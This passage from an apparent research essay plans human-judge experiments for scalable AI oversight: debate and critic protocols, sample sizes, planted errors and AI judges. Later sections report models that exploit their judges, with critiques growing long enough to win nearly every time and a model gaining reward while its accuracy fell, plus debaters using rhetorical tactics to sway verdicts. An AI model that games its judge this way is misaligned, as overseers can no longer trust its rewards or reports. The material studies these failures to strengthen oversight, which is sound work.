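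The researchers varied the display and the type of handoff. The transparent display had a panel showing the pilot's estimated workload and the levels at which the automation would step in or hand a task back. The opaque display showed only the switches for each task. In a voluntary handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest the handoff, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In a forced handoff, the system made the change itself. Each pilot worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations, in varied order.

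Pilots rated their workload from 1 to 10 every 30 seconds, answered SAGAT questions during pauses, and filled in the NASA-TLX after each ten-minute block. The team also recorded heart activity, pupil size and gaze, and gave the pilots questionnaires on awareness and trust. The table shows averages for some of these measures.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
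|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| SAGAT perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| SAGAT comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SAGAT projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

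Vogl and colleagues expected transparent displays to reduce workload but concluded that they increased it. They based this on a composite of ten measures, on which transparency had a clear effect (p = .002). The pilots didn't report a difference, either on NASA-TLX or in their ratings during the task. Only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed significantly between displays. Vogl and colleagues write that transparency made both worse, but the published averages are better with the transparent display. The averages for projection contradict the text in the same way.

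The table or the analysis may contain a reversed sign. The team built its composites with principal components analysis, which condenses many measures into a few, and the sign of each component is arbitrary. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence that transparency raises workload.

The results for handoffs are more consistent. Pilots understood the situation better when they controlled the handoffs, with average comprehension of 0.84 compared with 0.64, though they did slightly worse on perception. They also looked at the automated fuel task about half as much, which the researchers took as a sign of trust. The questionnaires on awareness and trust showed no significant difference, so a study using only these questionnaires would have missed both effects.

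An oversight researcher could copy this combination of measures, but should report each one separately as well as any composite. They should also take care with the SAGAT questions, one of which asked how many seconds remained until the next workload rating. That tests awareness of the experiment more than awareness of the job. Ten-minute blocks are also too short to show a vigilance decrement.

### Two protocols and two error rates

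Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a critic helps people catch an AI's mistakes, and whether the benefit lasts. In the first protocol, the judge reads an AI's 100-word answer to a question, followed by a 100-word defence of it. In the second, the judge reads the same answer with a 50-word defence and a 50-word attack. The critic attacks right answers as well as wrong ones, so an attack alone doesn't show that the answer is wrong. In both protocols, the judge states the probability that the answer is wrong, then accepts or rejects it. A debate between two opposing answers would not suit this experiment, because one of the two is always wrong, so the error rate could not vary.

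One group of judges sees wrong answers 50% of the time and another group 5% of the time. Every judge attends two two-hour sessions on different days, one for each protocol, and half the judges start with each protocol. A session has 100 answers in four blocks of 25. That allows 72 seconds per answer, including the time for ratings and probes. Reading 200 words takes about 50 of those seconds.

The items have to be this short because longer ones would require too many judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, allowed 15 minutes for a single six-turn debate with its instructions, practice and questionnaires. At that pace, a judge would complete eight items in two hours. If 5% of the answers were wrong, each judge would see an average of 0.4 wrong answers, and collecting 300 judgments of wrong answers would take 750 judges.

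Before starting, the experimenter tells everyone how much worse it is to miss a wrong answer than to reject a right one, so that judges in the 5% group don't simply accept everything. Nobody learns the correct answers until both sessions are over.

After each block, judges fill in the six NASA-TLX scales and answer a separate question about fatigue. Three times per session, the experimenter interrupts the judge before a verdict to ask, for example, which step of the answer the critic disputed, or whether the answer would still be correct if the critic were right. The experimenter uses these probes only on correct answers, because a question might alert the judge to one of the five wrong ones. The probed answers are excluded from the false alarm rate.

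For each block, the experimenter then calculates the share of wrong answers that judges rejected and the share of right answers that they rejected, and from these their sensitivity and response criterion. A further score comes from Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. Their agent score difference is

ASD = ln(p₁) − ln(p₀)

where p₁ is the probability that the judge gives to the AI's answer when it is right, and p₀ the probability when it is wrong. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.29. The score shows how much an AI gains by being right, which is the incentive that training on these judgments would create. A judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1 and scores zero, even if the AI is right 95% of the time.

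### How many judges

At a 5% error rate, 100 answers contain five wrong ones, so sixty judges give 300 judgments of wrong answers under each protocol. These judgments are not independent, because some judges are better than others and some errors are easier to spot. If every judge saw the same five errors, the experiment would reveal little about other errors.

The experimenter could instead draw the errors from a pool of 100, so that three judges see each one under each protocol. The number of independent trials that would give the same precision is then roughly

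N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ + (k − 1)τ]

where N is the number of error trials, m is the number of errors each judge sees and k is the number of judges who see each error. The correlation between one judge's verdicts on different errors is ρ, and the correlation between different judges' verdicts on the same error is τ. Suppose these are 0.1 and 0.2. The second should probably be the larger, since success in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment depended so heavily on the task.

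| | 5% error rate | 50% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong answers per judge in each session | 5 | 50 |
| Error trials per protocol | 300 | 1,500 |
| Judges who see each wrong answer | 3 | 15 |
| Equivalent independent trials | 167 | 172 |

The 50% group produces five times as many error trials but barely more information, because the trials come from half as many people looking at the same 100 errors. With 167 independent trials and a true detection rate of 70%, the margin of error is about seven percentage points.

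Comparing protocols is easier in one respect, because the same judges and errors appear under both, so differences among judges and among errors largely cancel. The same is true of comparisons over time if the experimenter places each error early for some judges and late for others. The next table gives rough figures for the 5% group, based on the number of error trials and a detection rate of about 70%.

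| Question | Difference with an 80% chance of showing up |
|---|---|
| Do judges catch more errors under one protocol? | 10 points |
| Under one protocol, do they catch fewer in the second hour? | 15 points |
| Does detection fall more under one protocol than under the other? | 21 points |

This design was meant to answer the last question, but 60 judges are enough only if the difference is huge. Even the second question is difficult to answer. Detection on the Mackworth clock fell by only about eight points. To detect a drop of that size between the two hours under one protocol, an experimenter would need about 370 error trials in each hour, or roughly 150 judges.

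None of this is especially expensive. At the $18 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid, 360 hours of work by the 90 judges would cost about $6,500. Quadrupling the 5% group to 240 judges would halve the differences in the table. The total would then be 1,080 hours, about as many as Khan and colleagues' project took, and would cost about $19,400. A laboratory that can't afford this should drop one of the protocols rather than spread 60 judges over more conditions.

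### Planted errors

Airports measure how well screeners detect rare threats during ordinary work. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image. The software can also tell screeners when they have missed a planted image (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

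Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and nearly 1.2 million planted images, which appeared in 2.9% of bags. To find out whether the scores reflected real skill, they compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better on the covert tests. But scores were higher on planted images than on covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of planted images will probably catch a smaller share of real weapons.

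An oversight laboratory could do the same by mixing answers with known errors into a judge's normal work. This would work even if nobody knew which of the other answers were right. The laboratory could take the errors from a model's past mistakes or have someone insert a flaw into a good answer, as Saunders and colleagues' labelers did with summaries.

The airport data also show how many planted errors it takes to assess one person. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, provided that screeners missed more than a tenth of the images. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for someone's job. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes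 k times as long:

r₂ = k r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) r₁]

Cutting the planted errors from 100 to five makes k 0.05 and reduces reliability from 0.7 to 0.10. The judges in the worked design might differ more from one another than trained screeners do, but even with the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, five errors give a reliability of only 0.36. The design can therefore compare protocols but not rank judges. At a 5% error rate, each judge would need roughly four to 20 sessions to reach a reliability of 0.7.

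Planted errors have to look like real ones. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners considered about a third of planted images unrealistic. Screeners at the European airport also found more of the planted images over the years, which could mean they had improved or had begun to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year. Judges might learn to recognise planted errors even faster if one person wrote them all in the same style.

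Planting errors also makes them more common. If an AI's answers are wrong once in a thousand, planting errors in 3% of them makes errors about 30 times as common. This may help judges stay alert, which is one reason airports plant threat images, but judges would probably catch a smaller share of errors if the laboratory stopped. Feedback about which errors were planted can also mislead people. An airport screener who learns that a suspicious bag contains no planted image may wrongly conclude that it contains no threat.

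### When measuring changes the judging

Ratings and probes can disturb the work they are meant to measure. Vogl and colleagues saved the NASA-TLX for the end of each block because answering its six questions during a task would disrupt it, and used a single quick rating while the pilots worked. Breaks can also restore attention, so stopping three times in a two-hour session to fill in a questionnaire might reverse some of the decline in attention that the experimenter hopes to observe.

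Asking judges about something can also prompt them to look for it. Liu and colleagues planted rhetorical tricks in debates and asked judges about them only after the verdict. Only 30% of the judges in their analysis could say which side had used tricks, and those who could were less likely to choose that side (48%, compared with 63% of the others). If the researchers had asked before the verdict, more judges might have noticed the tricks, and the experiment would have made debate look safer than it is.

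The experimenter in the worked design can check for such effects by giving a third of the judges no ratings or probes until the end of the session. With 100 error trials from these judges and 200 from the rest, the comparison would probably reveal only differences of about 16 points or more in detection. Smaller changes in reading time or false alarms would be visible, because each protocol also yields 5,700 verdicts on correct answers.

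### Machines that learn from their judges

Most human factors methods were developed for machines whose failures don't depend on the operator's weaknesses. A faulty altimeter, for example, doesn't fail more often when the pilot is tired. An AI debater trained to win may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so a detection rate measured before training may be far higher than the rate afterward.

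Liu and colleagues tested how much rhetorical tactics help a debater. They generated debates about detective stories in which one side argued for the real culprit and the other for an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side also used a rhetorical tactic: stating its main claim early to anchor the judge, adding an extra supporting reason, using professional-sounding jargon or committing logical fallacies. Across 369 people, each judging one debate, these tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experiment was too small to show whether any single tactic worked.

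The team kept only debates in which the tactic had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models, so tactics chosen at random might have less effect. But they simply told the debaters which tactics to use, and a debater trained on thousands of verdicts might find much more effective ones.

This has already happened with AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to criticise solutions to mathematics problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it kept the critic from explaining complicated points fully.

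After each round of training, an experimenter could look for the same problem in people by repeating a small version of the study with two panels, one of people whose verdicts the developers had used in training and one of newcomers. If only the first panel got worse at judging, the debater would have learned the habits of particular people, and new judges would help. If both got worse, it would have found a weakness that people share. A jury might not help then either, since Voudouris warns in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that combining verdicts can amplify a bias that all the jurors have. The workload ratings would help show whether the debater was winning by making its arguments exhausting to follow.

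The worked design also assumes the experimenter knows which answers are wrong. That may be impossible for the tasks where oversight matters most. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that a person's approval does not show that work is correct when the task is vague and hard to supervise, as much of alignment research is. Planted errors help only partly, because they are limited to mistakes somebody already understands. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add that current experiments rely on telling a model to be dishonest, and a model that is really trying to deceive people may behave differently.

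Studies also become outdated quickly, because models change faster than researchers can recruit and test people. Experimenters can reduce this problem by keeping the questionnaires, the procedure and some of the errors the same and replacing only the model. They should also describe the material by features that carry over to later models, such as its length, the error rate shown and the kind of error. For example, a finding that judges miss half of all arithmetic slips after an hour may still apply to later models.

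### If the judges are AI

A more basic objection is that AI is replacing people as judges. Mitchell and colleagues describe an economic shift towards training on feedback from AI (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF). An AI judge can give thousands of verdicts in the time a person takes to read one debate, and it doesn't tire. If AI judges provide nearly all the training signal, measuring human fatigue may seem pointless.

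The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues is strong evidence for the objection. When a model wrote solutions and a weaker AI judge scored them, the model learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap without a human judge.

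*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports more mixed results for AI judges, on programming and logic problems. A critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models. It helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairs, the judge checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken, and took the critic's disagreement as evidence without verifying it. This looks a lot like over-reliance in people. Carro and colleagues also found that debate helped human judges but mostly did not help weaker AI judges.

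Someone still has to check whether the AI judge is reliable. Kenton and colleagues could see their model exploiting the judge because they had an answer key, which they used only to measure the results. Without it, the rising reward would have looked like success. On tasks with no answer key, people have to do at least some of this checking.

Other AI models can help with oversight, but their mistakes overlap. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the more accurate of two AI models. On 12.7% of all questions, the people were right and that model was wrong. The errors of the two models, which come from different companies, had a correlation of 0.60,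 compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's.

The correction for clustered trials also applies to panels of judges. Three AI judges whose errors correlate at 0.60 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.60)). *SLMJury* (2026) found even less benefit among the best small models. The most accurate panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

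Shi and colleagues also show how easily people's contribution can shrink. Groups were right on 36.7% of the questions that one AI model got wrong when they worked unaided, but on only 20.6% when that model suggested up to three possible answers with reasons. The comparison was not randomised, but the drop is large. Methods for choosing between the human and AI answers also added little on average, so it isn't yet clear how to make good use of the fact that people and AI make different mistakes.

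Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that human judgment enters every stage of alignment training, from choosing data to auditing the finished system, and list limited attention among its main bottlenecks. If AI judges take over the routine verdicts, people will mostly do audits, where they will see long runs of good verdicts with occasional mistakes. That is much closer to the 5% group than to a consultancy. The objection is a good reason to run fewer experiments in which the AI is wrong half the time, but it makes studies of rare errors more important.

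Suppose people audit an AI judge whose verdicts are wrong 5% of the time. The auditors catch 60% of the wrong verdicts and mistakenly reject 5% of the right ones, so they reject 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 7.75% of everything. A laboratory that knows both rates from an experiment can recover the true figure:

(0.0775 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 5%

Suppose that tired auditors catch only 45% of the wrong verdicts. They reject 7.0% of the total, and the same correction gives an error rate of 3.6%. The AI judge would appear to have improved only because the auditors missed more of its errors.
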